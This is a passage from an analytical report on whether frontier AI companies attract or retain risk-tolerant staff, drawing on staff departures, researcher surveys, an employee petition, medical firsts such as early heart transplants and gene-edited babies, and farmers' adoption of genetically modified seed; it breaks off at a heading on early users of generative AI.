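If promotion favoured less worried people, senior staff should be less worried than junior staff. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, described the opposite in September 2026, writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). This may be because senior staff know more about the technology, or because they joined when AI companies attracted more worried people. Marks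 gave an impression rather than a measurement, but it is hard to reconcile with promotion that screens out worried people.

Departures attract the most attention, but in a fast-growing company they may do the least to change the staff. Suppose headcount is multiplied by *g* each year and a group leaves at a yearly rate *d*. In the long run, the group's size is proportional to

yearly hires / (*g* − 1 + *d*)

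If half the new hires are worried, and 20% of worried staff leave each year compared with 10% of the rest, the worried share in a company of constant size settles at 33%. In a company that doubles every year, it settles at 48%. The OpenAI employee said OpenAI had roughly doubled every year. At that pace, a company's makeup depends almost entirely on who it hires, though the people who leave may have had more influence than their replacements.

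### Who has left, and where they went

In 2024, departures cut OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of AI from about 30 to 16, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit that April (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned in May. They had jointly led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than humans. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team, although some of its members continued similar work elsewhere in the company. John Schulman, a co-founder, was among those who had left by August.

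Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated and described "people sort of individually giving up". He thought the company was increasingly marginalizing people who focused on safety. He saw no way to reverse this after November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman, Altman quickly returned, and three directors who focused on safety lost their seats. But Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone who left, and Goldman gives no departure rate for the rest of OpenAI, so it is unclear whether safety staff were leaving unusually fast. A spokesperson said OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

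The OpenAI employee similarly said that most people worried about existential risk who left did so because they "felt sidelined/unhappy". The employee knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such beliefs, in complicated circumstances. A commenter replied that a company that puts worried people off applying and sidelines those it already employs is in effect filtering them out. Resignations and dismissals have the same effect on the makeup of the staff, but they call for different remedies, because protection against dismissal would not help people who leave out of frustration.

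Many of those who left OpenAI stayed in AI. Goldman names ten people besides Kokotajlo who left. By July 2026, at least four of the ten had moved to another frontier company. Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov and Steven Bills appeared as Anthropic employees on a public list compiled for the petition discussed below. Schulman was chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI developer, and Sutskever was running Safe Superintelligence.

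Such moves redistribute cautious staff without removing them from the frontier. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are worried, and 100 worried people move from one to the other. The worried share falls to 11% at the company they left and rises to 27% at the one they joined, but stays at 20% across both. The moves could still increase the danger. In Polborn's model, the loosest developer determines the risk for everyone, so the risk depends on the company they left. On the other hand, one large group of worried people at the new company may get its way more often than two smaller groups at separate companies would.

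Jacob Coxon spent about three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI, and moved to Anthropic in 2026. He resigned on September 8, after four months there. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was leaving the industry altogether.

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. If he is right that the problem at Anthropic is mainly rivalry, replacing its researchers with more worried ones would change little.

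He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. That makes his worry more credible, though he still had shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners in future.

Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic earlier, gave vaguer reasons. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* quotes Sharma as saying that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but Sharma was also worried about a series of world crises besides AI.

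Some people who leave later return. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee the week Coxon resigned. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence unless researchers first find more robust ways to align it. News of resignations therefore gives a one-sided picture, since worried people who join or return seldom attract as much attention.

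### What surveys of researchers find

The largest relevant survey did not find that company researchers worry less about catastrophe than university researchers do, as would be expected if AI companies select people who think the danger is small. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers, in the summer of 2024, and analysed answers from 4,260 of them. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% of the 3,718 who answered named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) or misinformation (8.8%). The proportion naming existential risk was consistent between academia and industry, according to *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a summary by Karanam, a member of the team at University College London.

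This is evidence against selection by belief in the AI industry as a whole, but only weak evidence about the frontier. Universities and research organizations employed 77% of respondents, and the other 23% included everyone in industry and government. If those proportions held for this question, at most about 850 answers came from industry, and only about 29 of those named existential risk. With so few, the survey could easily miss a real difference of one percentage point, which is almost a third of the share who named that risk. Frontier staff would have been an even smaller group, and the published results do not separate them from people at other firms.

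Company researchers were, however, more likely than the others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. This fits the claim somewhat better, although they could have formed that opinion because they worked for a company.

The survey's response rate was 7.6%, counting everyone who started it, and the 4,260 people in the analysis were 4.3% of those invited. If people who worry most about existential risk were half as likely to answer as everyone else, their true share would be 6.6%, and if they were twice as likely, it would be 1.7%. They would be a small minority in either case, but non-response could still hide a difference between sectors, for instance if worried company staff were more reluctant to answer than worried academics.

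O'Donovan and colleagues also asked respondents for their single main worry, not for a probability. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5%, as Nolan notes. Someone who gives that estimate could still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues object to a later AI Impacts survey because, they argue, asking for probabilities hides how uncertain researchers are. But their own question can't show how many people take extinction seriously without ranking it first.

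About half of the survey's respondents thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, was inevitable. Of this group, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. They were also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Among founders, too, believing that AGI is inevitable seems to go with both worry and haste.

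Interviews with people at frontier companies and in universities found more concern at the companies. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven from frontier companies, four who used to work at one and nine academics. They asked about AI that could do AI research and so speed up its own improvement. Twenty interviewees called this one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Everyone at a frontier company said that colleagues discussed such scenarios regularly, and some said that their leaders encouraged this. Many of the academics had given the possibility little thought, and one said that people who raise it risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

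Some participants explained the gap partly by selection, saying that "deep believers" often leave universities for frontier companies. Others pointed to what people see at work, and one former frontier researcher said that insiders had watched the models improve and the sceptics' predictions fail. More sceptical participants noted that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate what their technology will do. All three factors would lead frontier staff to expect faster progress, and none implies that they are less tolerant of risk.

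The interviews can't show how common these views are, and they are more useful for explaining why the two groups disagree than for measuring how much. Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 (14%) agreed to talk. Ten of them came through personal networks or recommendations from other participants. Seven more had written papers that turned up in searches for terms such as "intelligence explosion", so the sample leaned towards people already interested in the subject.

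The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The UCL survey counted any firm with an AI researcher as "industry", and it collected its answers a year before the interviews. Researchers who improve product recommendations for a retailer may have views much like a professor's even if those training frontier models do not.

### Who signed *Pacing the Frontier*

On July 28, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition for a way to slow AI development. It drew far more frontier staff than either study. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 by early August.

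Many of them worked on making models more capable, so serious worry is evidently not limited to safety teams. Those working on capabilities included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of the base models behind Anthropic's Claude. An OpenAI researcher who does similar work to Joseph's wrote of being "quite afraid of all paths" that do not include a negotiated slowdown soon.

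In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi relayed a rough estimate of the share of each company's staff who signed the open letter, based on LinkedIn headcounts.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign the petition as OpenAI's. Both the moves from OpenAI to Anthropic and a reputation for caution that attracts worried applicants would produce a gap in that direction, but the petition may also have circulated more widely at Anthropic. The figure for Google DeepMind is the least reliable, because the list gives most of these signatories' employer only as Google and includes some from other divisions, such as Google Cloud. thezvi noted that xAI was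 conspicuously missing.

These shares do not measure how many employees are worried. Some worried employees will not have seen the petition in time or dared to sign it, so the true number could be much higher. On the other hand, signing carried little risk at Anthropic and OpenAI, since both companies endorsed the petition. Its organizers also seem to have chosen wording that people with different views could accept. One Anthropic signatory wrote that the current pace was not yet dangerous, and one from OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead.

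The petition also does not show whether frontier staff are more or less worried than the rest of the field, because nobody presented the same text to a comparable group of academics. But it is evidence against the idea that the frontier has filtered out everyone who takes the danger seriously.

### Worried people who stay

Coxon signed the petition and resigned six weeks later, but most of the other signers presumably stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is the clearest case of someone who shares Coxon's fears and stays. He wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

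Axios points out that when people inside a laboratory give a 10% chance of doom, the number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. Even a firm estimate predicts little about whether someone will quit, because one person's resignation barely changes the total risk.

Suppose that a researcher's departure would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average, but it would improve the researcher's own chance of survival by only one in a million. A researcher who values their own life at $10 million and considers only their own survival should give up no more than $10 for that improvement, far less than the salary at stake. This is the externality described earlier, and it can lead someone who is frightened to stay in the job even if they have no taste for risk.

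Other worried people stay because, like some of the founders, they think their company would use its power better than whichever one would replace it. A commenter on the essay found it troubling that people at so many AI companies believe this about their own employer, since they can't all be right. Kokotajlo told Goldman that such conclusions were unsurprising, because majority opinion and incentives determine what counts as reasonable inside a company. If so, some of the beliefs that seem to result from selection form after people are hired.

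The OpenAI employee gave a more ordinary reason why some colleagues never took the risk seriously, which was that most people think more about pay, family and pleasant colleagues than about where the technology is heading. The employee also said that OpenAI had grown so fast that groups of recruits from Google and Amazon had brought their old companies' cultures with them. A company's staff can therefore become less worried on average simply because it hires many ordinary engineers.

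These explanations differ in what they imply about risk tolerance, and neither the UCL survey nor the interviews can distinguish between them. Neither study reports how large a chance of disaster its participants would accept, or what would make them leave.

### Should a worried researcher take the job?

If worried people refuse to work at frontier companies, they may slow AI development, or they may leave it to people who care less. The online essay *Devil's Advocate* argues that the result depends on how many people already work in the field. Refusals slow progress when relevant skills are scarce, and may stop it when a field is very small. Once enough people work in the field, the essay argues, telling conscientious people to stay out mainly makes it less conscientious. An email published in Marginal Revolution's *A brief observation on AGI risk and employee selection (from my email)*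 similarly argues that stigma would discourage thoughtful people more than others.

Suppose a company has 100 research jobs, and worried people would take 30 of them. If they all refuse and equally skilled people take the jobs instead, the company works just as fast but has no worried researchers. If nobody else has the skills, those 30 jobs stay empty. Refusing changes the makeup of the staff in both cases but slows the work only in the second. The very high salaries that frontier companies pay suggest that the best researchers, at least, are hard to replace, and Sun made the same point about scarcity to Qureshi.

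The case for joining also assumes that worried staff make a company behave better. A reply to *Devil's Advocate* denied this, arguing that being thoughtful does not help anyone make AI safe. Conscientious people might refuse to build AI, but then they couldn't keep a job building it. *Devil's Advocate* itself concedes that conscientious people should spend their time elsewhere if a company is certain to fail at safety whatever its staff do.

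Others who advise against joining argue that a company changes new employees more than they change it. Newcomers have little influence, and the most sensitive information goes to senior staff. Safety research can also make products easier to sell. Training models on human feedback, for instance, improved safety and also made chatbots commercially useful. On this view, someone who joins only to do safety work may still speed up development.

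OpenAI's history offers some evidence for each side. According to Kokotajlo, about 30 people there worked on long-term safety, and the chief scientist was among their leaders, but they could not stop the company from turning towards products. Yet Kokotajlo did not regret joining. He thought that he had learned useful things and "probably made a positive difference", and wished only that he had left sooner. Nobody can tell from OpenAI's record how much these people achieved, because nobody can observe how the company would have behaved without them.

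Both arguments may weaken as AI takes over more of the research. Joseph, the Anthropic signatory who leads base-model training, wrote that the models do more of the work every month. As they do more, a refusal slows the company less. But staff may also lose influence inside it, because a company that needs fewer researchers has less reason to fear losing them. One professor told Field and colleagues, "You become irrelevant," and said that the companies would eventually not need so many researchers.

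## What first-in-human medicine shows

Research on founders and laboratory staff shows little about how willing these people are to endanger others. Medicine offers better evidence, because a surgeon who is the first to try an operation risks their own career and the patient's life. Historians and official inquiries have also recorded who else could have gone first and why they didn't.

The first use of a treatment in people requires a doctor or scientist to carry it out, someone to pay for it, and a patient or volunteer to undergo it. Any one of them could be unusually risk-tolerant while the others are not.

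### Barnard and Shumway

On 3 December 1967, Christiaan Barnard of Groote Schuur Hospital in Cape Town performed the first human-to-human heart transplant. His patient, Louis Washkansky, was dying of heart failure and lived 18 days after the operation. The medical world had expected Norman Shumway of Stanford to be first, according to Stanford Medicine's *Magical moment*. Shumway and Richard Lower had successfully transplanted a dog's heart in 1959, and Shumway's group had spent the next eight years learning how to preserve donor hearts and how the body rejects them. Barnard used the surgical technique they had developed.

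He also prepared much less than they had. According to Cooper's *Christiaan Barnard* (2018), he practised the operation on dogs but made little attempt to keep them alive afterwards. He spent three months in Richmond, Virginia, learning how to control rejection in kidney patients, and then did a single kidney transplant in Cape Town. His two main assistants had never seen a heart transplant, even in a dog. He told neither the hospital's superintendent nor the head of surgery what he was about to do.

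Some people accused Barnard of recklessness. Stolf (2026), in *Christiaan Neethling Barnard*, disagrees because Barnard had mastered the surgery in dogs and had trained in controlling organ rejection. Barnard's later results give Stolf some support. Brink and Hassoulas (2009), in *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation*, report that four of the first ten heart transplant patients at Groote Schuur lived for more than a year. Only 18% of the 166 people who received a heart worldwide from 1968 to 1970 lived that long. But a team with the worldwide odds would do at least as well as Barnard about 9% of the time by luck, and some of his ten patients had surgery after 1970, when doctors knew more.

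Cooper's account and Brink and Hassoulas's agree that in the first heart transplant, Barnard switched off the donor's ventilator and waited for her heart to stop, to avoid legal trouble. The delay could have ruined the heart, and Cooper remarks that some might call it "recklessness". The wait also counts against a common explanation for Barnard's lead, that South African law allowed him to take a beating heart from a brain-dead donor. The National Library of Medicine's *Replacing Hearts* says that he could do this, whereas American law recognized death only when the heart stopped.

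Barnard therefore took a medical risk to avoid a legal one. Five weeks later, Shumway did the reverse, relying on a neurologist's confirmation of brain death for a donor whose heart was still beating when she reached the hospital. According to Stanford Medicine, his assistant asked during the operation whether it was legal, and Shumway replied, "I guess we'll see." The county coroner later threatened to bring murder charges. It is hard to say which surgeon was more cautious.

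Luck also affected the order. Shumway's team announced on 20 November 1967 that it was ready, but a possible patient had already died before a donor appeared, and the next match came in January. Adrian Kantrowitz in New York had come close the year before. According to the National Library of Medicine, his team had by then done more than 400 transplants in puppies. It had a dying baby and a donor ready for surgery. The surgeons waited for the donor's heart to stop, as American law required, and found it too weak to use. If the donor's heart had been stronger, one of the best-prepared teams in the world would probably have gone first.

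Barnard looks hasty next to Shumway and Kantrowitz but careful next to the surgeons who followed him. They did about 100 heart transplants in 1968, though many surgeons had almost no experience of transplants, in animals or people. Two-thirds of the patients in this first wave died within three months. Barnard had shown that the operation was possible, which removed one reason to wait. Stolf recounts that Euryclides Zerbini, in Brazil, had twice rejected the idea as premature but began preparing his team the day after Barnard's operation. If AI follows the same pattern, the least careful developers may be those who rush to copy a breakthrough rather than those who make it.

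Most of these surgeons soon gave up. In 1970 the American Heart Association led a call for a moratorium on heart transplants. Teams at Stanford, Cape Town, Richmond and a hospital in Paris carried on despite it, according to Brink and Hassoulas. Shumway and Barnard ran two of these four programmes, and Lower had led the research in Richmond. Laboratory experience therefore seems to have helped teams stay in the field, even if haste helped surgeons enter it. Patients died within weeks and the press reported it, so an unprepared team could not hide its results for long.

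### Cooley's artificial heart

A dispute in Houston is better evidence that the bolder person goes first, because it involved two surgeons working under the same law and with nearly the same device. Michael DeBakey's laboratory at Baylor College of Medicine was developing an artificial heart with a federal grant. His colleague Denton Cooley implanted one in a patient in April 1969, while DeBakey was in Washington to discuss the project.

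The device was not ready by the standards of the laboratory that built it. Researchers had tested it in seven calves that year. *Nothing like a good feud to spark competition*, by Joseph Coselli, a surgeon who worked with both men, reports that four died on the operating table and the last survived for 44 hours without regaining neurological function. Cooley's own account (2011) mentions the 44 hours but not the calf's condition.

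Cooley's patient, Haskell Karp, had a failing heart that surgery could not repair. The artificial heart kept him alive for 64 hours until Cooley replaced it with a donor heart. Karp died of pneumonia about a day and a half later. *Stolen Heart* (Miller, 2023) reports that a Baylor inquiry concluded that Cooley and his collaborator, Domingo Liotta, had taken the device from DeBakey's laboratory and used it without approval from the committee that protected research subjects. Baylor then asked its staff to sign a promise to get such approval in future. Cooley was the only one of more than 1,300 people who refused to sign, and he resigned.

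Cooley denied stealing the heart, but he wrote that he was determined that the first implant would happen at his own institute, and that he did not ask DeBakey's permission because he knew what the answer would be. He added that he had sometimes accepted "an extra personal risk" where other surgeons held back, although the personal risk was to his reputation and it was Karp's life that was in danger.

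In Cooley's defence, Karp would have died on the operating table without the device, and a court dismissed the family's lawsuit. Miller says the American College of Surgeons censured Cooley, while Coselli says it found that a doctor should do whatever is reasonable to save a life in an emergency. But Cooley had arranged for the device to be there before the emergency began, so the emergency cannot explain why he bypassed the committee.

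Liotta's part in the affair resembles the sorting of staff between AI companies. He worked for DeBakey and found the pace frustratingly slow. Miller writes that Cooley recruited him, while Cooley writes that Liotta approached him. Either way, Liotta wanted to move faster and ended up working with a leader who was willing to.

### He Jiankui and the scientists who held back

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, created the first gene-edited babies, twin girls whose birth became public in November 2018. He used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to alter a gene called *CCR5* in embryos so that the children would resist HIV. Leaders of the field had repeatedly advised against attempting this. *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* (Greely, 2019) recounts that a summit in December 2015 declared it irresponsible to try until scientists had resolved the safety problems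 and society broadly agreed.

At a meeting in California in early 2017, He Jiankui likewise told other researchers that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) reports that he applied to a hospital for ethical approval to do it five weeks later. He was not technically ahead of the field, since several Chinese groups had already edited human embryos that could not develop into babies, and one of them had edited the same gene.

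The medical case for the experiment was weak. All the fathers had HIV, but washing the sperm already prevented them from passing it on. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports that neither twin received the exact mutation He intended and that both had unintended changes elsewhere in their DNA. An official inquiry found that He had forged ethical review papers and had other people take blood tests in place of the fathers. A court sentenced him to three years in prison.

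Chen and colleagues object to calling He Jiankui a rogue, because China's rules on gene editing were weak and its government rewarded scientists for being first in the world. He also had plenty of money and powerful supporters. These conditions made the experiment easier, but other Chinese scientists worked under the same rules and stopped short of starting a pregnancy, so He's willingness to go ahead set him apart.

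Several people warned He. Matthew Porteus, a gene-editing researcher at Stanford, told The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment* (2018) that he had been angry at He's "recklessness". A publicist who worked for He later listed about 60 outsiders who knew or suspected what He was doing, and Chen and colleagues note that none of them made it public. The case resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that a lack of information cannot explain He's decision, since he had heard the objections and had stated the main one himself. He may have convinced himself that his later work had solved the safety problems, or he may have cared more about being first. Greely favours ambition as the explanation, writing that He "gambled his high-flying present for the hopes of an even higher-flying future".

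### Firsts that caused no scandal

These three cases are famous partly because they were dramatic, so they probably exaggerate how often the boldest person goes first. If one medical first in ten is reckless, and historians are ten times as likely to write about a reckless first as about any other, just over half of the firsts in the history books will be reckless.

Some of the best-prepared groups went first. DeBakey's programme was among the first to use a pump that assists a weak heart without replacing it, and in 1966 he reported that a patient supported by one had recovered fully. James Hardy of the University of Mississippi had done more than 200 transplants in animals before he put a heart into a patient in 1964, according to *The history of cardiac xenotransplantation*. But being well prepared did not always mean being cautious. Hardy had no human donor at the right moment, so he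 used a chimpanzee's heart, and the operation failed.

New drugs provide many more examples, most of which attract no attention. The company that owns a new drug usually decides when to test it in people, and has usually studied it the longest. No rival can legally give the same drug to people first, so the decision doesn't fall to the most optimistic of many companies. But companies race to develop similar drugs, and a close rival could still tempt a company to start testing too soon.

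### Who takes the first dose

Companies usually give a new drug first to paid, healthy volunteers, who cannot benefit from it medically. This stage, called phase 1, mainly tests safety. If going first attracted people who like danger, these volunteers should be the clearest example.

Research summarized in *Healthy volunteers' perceptions of risk in US Phase I clinical trials* finds that healthy volunteers take part mainly for the money and generally consider the risk low. Some compare it with other risks in their lives, such as those that come with poverty. They are largely right about the typical trial, since headaches and stomach problems are common but serious injuries are rare. Many take part in one trial after another, so they can also judge the risk from experience.

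Volunteers are selective about which paid trials they join. *Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials*, based on interviews with 178 of them, describes how they judge each study by factors such as the type of drug, the procedures and the pay. *How to Optimize Healthy Volunteer Screening and Enrolment in Clinical Trials*, published in 2026, also found that volunteers weigh the money against the burden and the risk. More than half of its participants said other benefits mattered too, such as helping science or getting a free medical examination.

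The same study cites earlier survey evidence that volunteers are less willing to join trials they see as high-risk, including first-in-human trials. One would expect the opposite if the main attraction were sensation seeking, the enjoyment of new and intense experiences. This doesn't show that volunteers are as cautious as everyone else, because these surveys question people who already take part in trials. *Participant Reflections on Their Experiences* (Wunderlich, Chang and colleagues, 2023), for example, surveyed 152 people who had all been in at least one vaccine or infection study at Johns Hopkins University. A fair test of sensation seeking would compare volunteers with people of similar age and income who had heard about the same trial and declined to join.

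Poverty can produce the same behaviour as risk tolerance. Someone who needs $3,000 for rent may join a trial that an equally cautious person with savings would refuse. This is an incentive effect on the volunteer, and higher pay would attract people who are more cautious.

### Six men in London

The best-known disaster in a phase 1 trial happened because the sponsor misjudged the danger. The German company TeGenero had developed an antibody, TGN1412, to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. T cells, which help direct the immune system, normally need two signals to activate, but *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm* explains that TGN1412 could activate them without the first.

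TeGenero set the first human dose of the antibody at 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in monkeys, and the British regulator approved the trial. On 13 March 2006, staff at Northwick Park Hospital in London began giving infusions to eight healthy men, about ten minutes apart. Six received the antibody and two a placebo.

The first man began to feel ill about an hour after his infusion. By then, the staff had dosed all or nearly all of the others. The six who had received the antibody suffered a cytokine storm, a flood of the signalling molecules that cause inflammation. Within a day they were in intensive care with failing organs. All six survived, but some had permanent injuries, according to *Living in LALA land?*.

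A later review, *TGN1412: From Discovery to Disaster*, describes several missed warnings. The monkeys had released small amounts of cytokines, which should have made the researchers more careful, and too few tests had used human cells. The drug was much stronger in people than in monkeys, possibly because of a subtle difference in its target. TeGenero's safety margin looked wide, but it was calculated from monkeys, which were a poor guide to the human response.

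This account doesn't require anyone to have had an unusual taste for risk. The regulator relied on much the same evidence and reached the same conclusion, so more cautious managers at TeGenero might have changed little unless they had also asked for different tests. But the ten-minute gap between infusions was a choice, and lengthening it required no new science. If the staff had waited a day after the first man, the drug would have injured one person instead of six.

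An expert group led by Gordon Duff recommended changes, and European guidelines followed. Sponsors of risky new drugs now generally dose one person first and wait before dosing the next. They have to justify the starting dose by the smallest amount likely to have any effect in humans, as well as by what animals tolerated. They specify before the trial which reactions will stop it, and independent experts may review the plan or the results.

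Dosing one person at a time works best against harm that is fast and common. Suppose a drug injures each person who takes it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Giving it to six people at once injures 6*q* of them on average. Giving it to one at a time, and stopping at the first injury, injures an average of

1 − (1 − *q*)⁶

If the drug injures everyone, as TGN1412 did, the average number of injuries falls from six to one. If *q* is 10%, it falls only from 0.60 to 0.47, because the first few people will probably be unharmed. This safeguard would not prevent injuries that take years to appear.

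### Rules about who and rules about how

Some medical safeguards affect who goes first, while others make the first attempt safer whoever makes it.

| Safeguard | Does it change who goes first? | Does it make the attempt safer? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by an ethics committee | Yes, if people ask for it | Yes, if the committee demands changes |
| Dismissal, prosecution or shunning | Yes, if people expect to be caught and punished | No |
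| A duty to report colleagues' plans | Yes, if someone knows and speaks up | No |
| A justified starting dose | Hardly | Yes |
| Dosing one person first | Hardly | Yes |
| Independent stopping rules | Hardly | Yes |

Rules about who may go first can backfire if only careful people obey them. The consensus against gene-edited babies held back almost everyone who could have made them, leaving someone willing to ignore it to go first. Such rules still prevent many attempts, but those that do happen are likely to come from less cautious people. But breaking with a consensus is not always reckless. Stanford ignored the moratorium on heart transplants, and its persistent research did much to make the operation routine.

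Predictable punishment would better deter people like He. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on patients without approval in 1980, and his career never recovered, according to Greely. Cooley lost his position at Baylor but later ran a leading heart institute and received the National Medal of Technology. Greely wanted scientists to shun He for a long time so that others would regard such an experiment as "a suicidal career move". Greely also thought scientists should probably have a duty to report colleagues' dangerous research. Porteus had considered telling someone about He's plans but did not know whom to tell.

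Rules about how to run a first-in-human trial don't depend on finding the right person to run it. If TeGenero had waited between infusions, five men would have escaped injury even though its managers would have been just as wrong about the drug. But a sponsor still has to follow such rules, and He Jiankui's case shows that a determined person can evade them, as well as rules about who may run a trial.

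### What AI lacks

Most people who are the first to receive a medical treatment have agreed to it. Washkansky knew that he would soon die without a new heart, and the men in London had signed consent forms, though nobody could have told them the true danger. The people an AI system might harm usually haven't agreed to the risk and may not know that anyone is testing the system. A surgeon who tries a risky operation on a dying patient may not be willing to endanger healthy strangers, so the history of heart surgery is weak evidence about how AI developers would treat the public.

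A drug also harms only those who take it. TGN1412 could not spread beyond the six men, so waiting a day after the first dose would have limited the damage. An AI developer can release a system in stages too, but a model that attackers steal or that acts over the internet may harm people outside the first group of users. A staged release therefore limits the harm only if the developer can also keep the system contained.

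Gene editing is the medical case most like AI in both respects. The twins could not consent, and they may pass the changes in their DNA to their own children. It is also the clearest case in which the first person to act was less cautious than others with the same ability.

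## Early users and deployers

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), which became the standard account of how new products spread, the sociologist Everett Rogers called the first 2.5% of adopters innovators and described them as venturesome. He called the next 13.5% early adopters. If his description fits AI, developers first learn how their systems behave from people who are unusually willing to take chances.

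But the earliest adopters differ from other people in more than temperament. In 1956, agricultural researchers described the first farmers to try new methods as more inclined to take risks, but also as richer and better educated, with larger farms. A rich farmer can try a new seed on one field and easily survive a bad harvest, and so may look bold to the neighbours without liking risk any more than they do.

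### Farmers and genetically modified seed

Researchers have to measure risk preferences directly to separate temperament from wealth. *Time to Change What to Sow* (Liu, 2013) measured them in 320 cotton farmers in four Chinese provinces. The farmers had all switched to Bt cotton, which is genetically modified to kill the bollworm, their main pest. Bt cotton produced higher yields than ordinary cotton and was no riskier, but the first farmer switched in 1993 and the last about ten years later.

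In 2006 the farmers reported when they had switched. Nearly all of them also made 35 choices between pairs of lotteries, then played one of the lotteries for real money. Farmers whose choices showed more risk aversion or loss aversion had switched later. At any given time, a strongly risk-averse farmer was about 30% less likely to switch than one who was indifferent to risk. A farmer whose loss aversion was one standard deviation above average was 12% less likely to switch than the average farmer.

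Wealth probably doesn't explain these results. Liu had no record of what the farmers owned before they switched, but the effect of risk aversion remained among the households that were richest in 2001. The new seed also cost at most five to ten days' wages, and farmers could try a little first. Farm size made no significant difference, perhaps because villages assign the land. Risk-averse farmers also didn't seem to have fewer contacts who could tell them about the seed, judging by measures such as how many weddings they had attended. The main weakness is that risk aversion, unlike loss aversion, no longer had a significant effect in a model that made fewer assumptions about how adoption spreads over time.

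In an earlier survey, 70 of 72 farmers who had not switched to Bt cotton in the first year said they had doubted that the seed would work. In Liu's model, such doubts make the seed a gamble, so cautious farmers should wait. If they trust it to kill pests, it works like insurance and they should switch first.

Something like the second case happened in the United States. *The roles of risk and ambiguity in technology adoption* (Barham, Chavas and colleagues, 2014) studied 191 farmers in Minnesota and Wisconsin. The farmers chose between a guaranteed $10 and a gamble on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag. They knew that half the chips in one bag were red, but knew nothing about the mix in another. Farmers who demanded better terms for the second bag were averse to ambiguity, meaning they disliked not knowing the odds.

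Ambiguity-averse farmers were quicker to plant genetically modified corn. Barham and colleagues suggest this is because most such corn resists insects, and farmers find insect attacks hard to predict. Ambiguity aversion had a smaller and mostly insignificant effect on the adoption of modified soybeans, which help only against weeds, a more predictable problem.

The size of these effects shows how unusual the first adopters are likely to be. If a trait follows a bell curve, and each extra standard deviation multiplies the chance of adopting by the same factor, the very first adopters differ from the population average by a mean of ln(factor) standard deviations. This follows from the covariance formula at the start of the report.

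| Trait and crop | Change in the chance of adopting at a given time, per standard deviation | Implied difference among the very first adopters, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion, Chinese cotton | −12% | −0.13 |
| Risk aversion, US corn | −8% | −0.08 |
| Ambiguity aversion, US corn | +50% | +0.40 |
| Risk aversion, US soybeans | +13% | +0.12 |
| Ambiguity aversion, US soybeans | +13% | +0.12 |

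Of the American estimates in the table, only the one for ambiguity aversion and corn is statistically significant. Only 5% to 15% of the farmers contacted for the American study took part, and about a third of participants answered too inconsistently for their ambiguity aversion to be measured. Farm size clearly mattered, with each extra 1,000 acres associated with a 25% to 37% higher chance of adopting corn.

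*Risk and Ambiguity Preferences*, a study in India, found nearly the reverse of both results. Ambiguity-averse farmers preferred familiar rice seed, and loss-averse farmers were generally more willing to switch. On this evidence, whether the first users of a technology are bolder than other people depends on whether the technology seems to add or remove uncertainty.

### Who took up generative AI first

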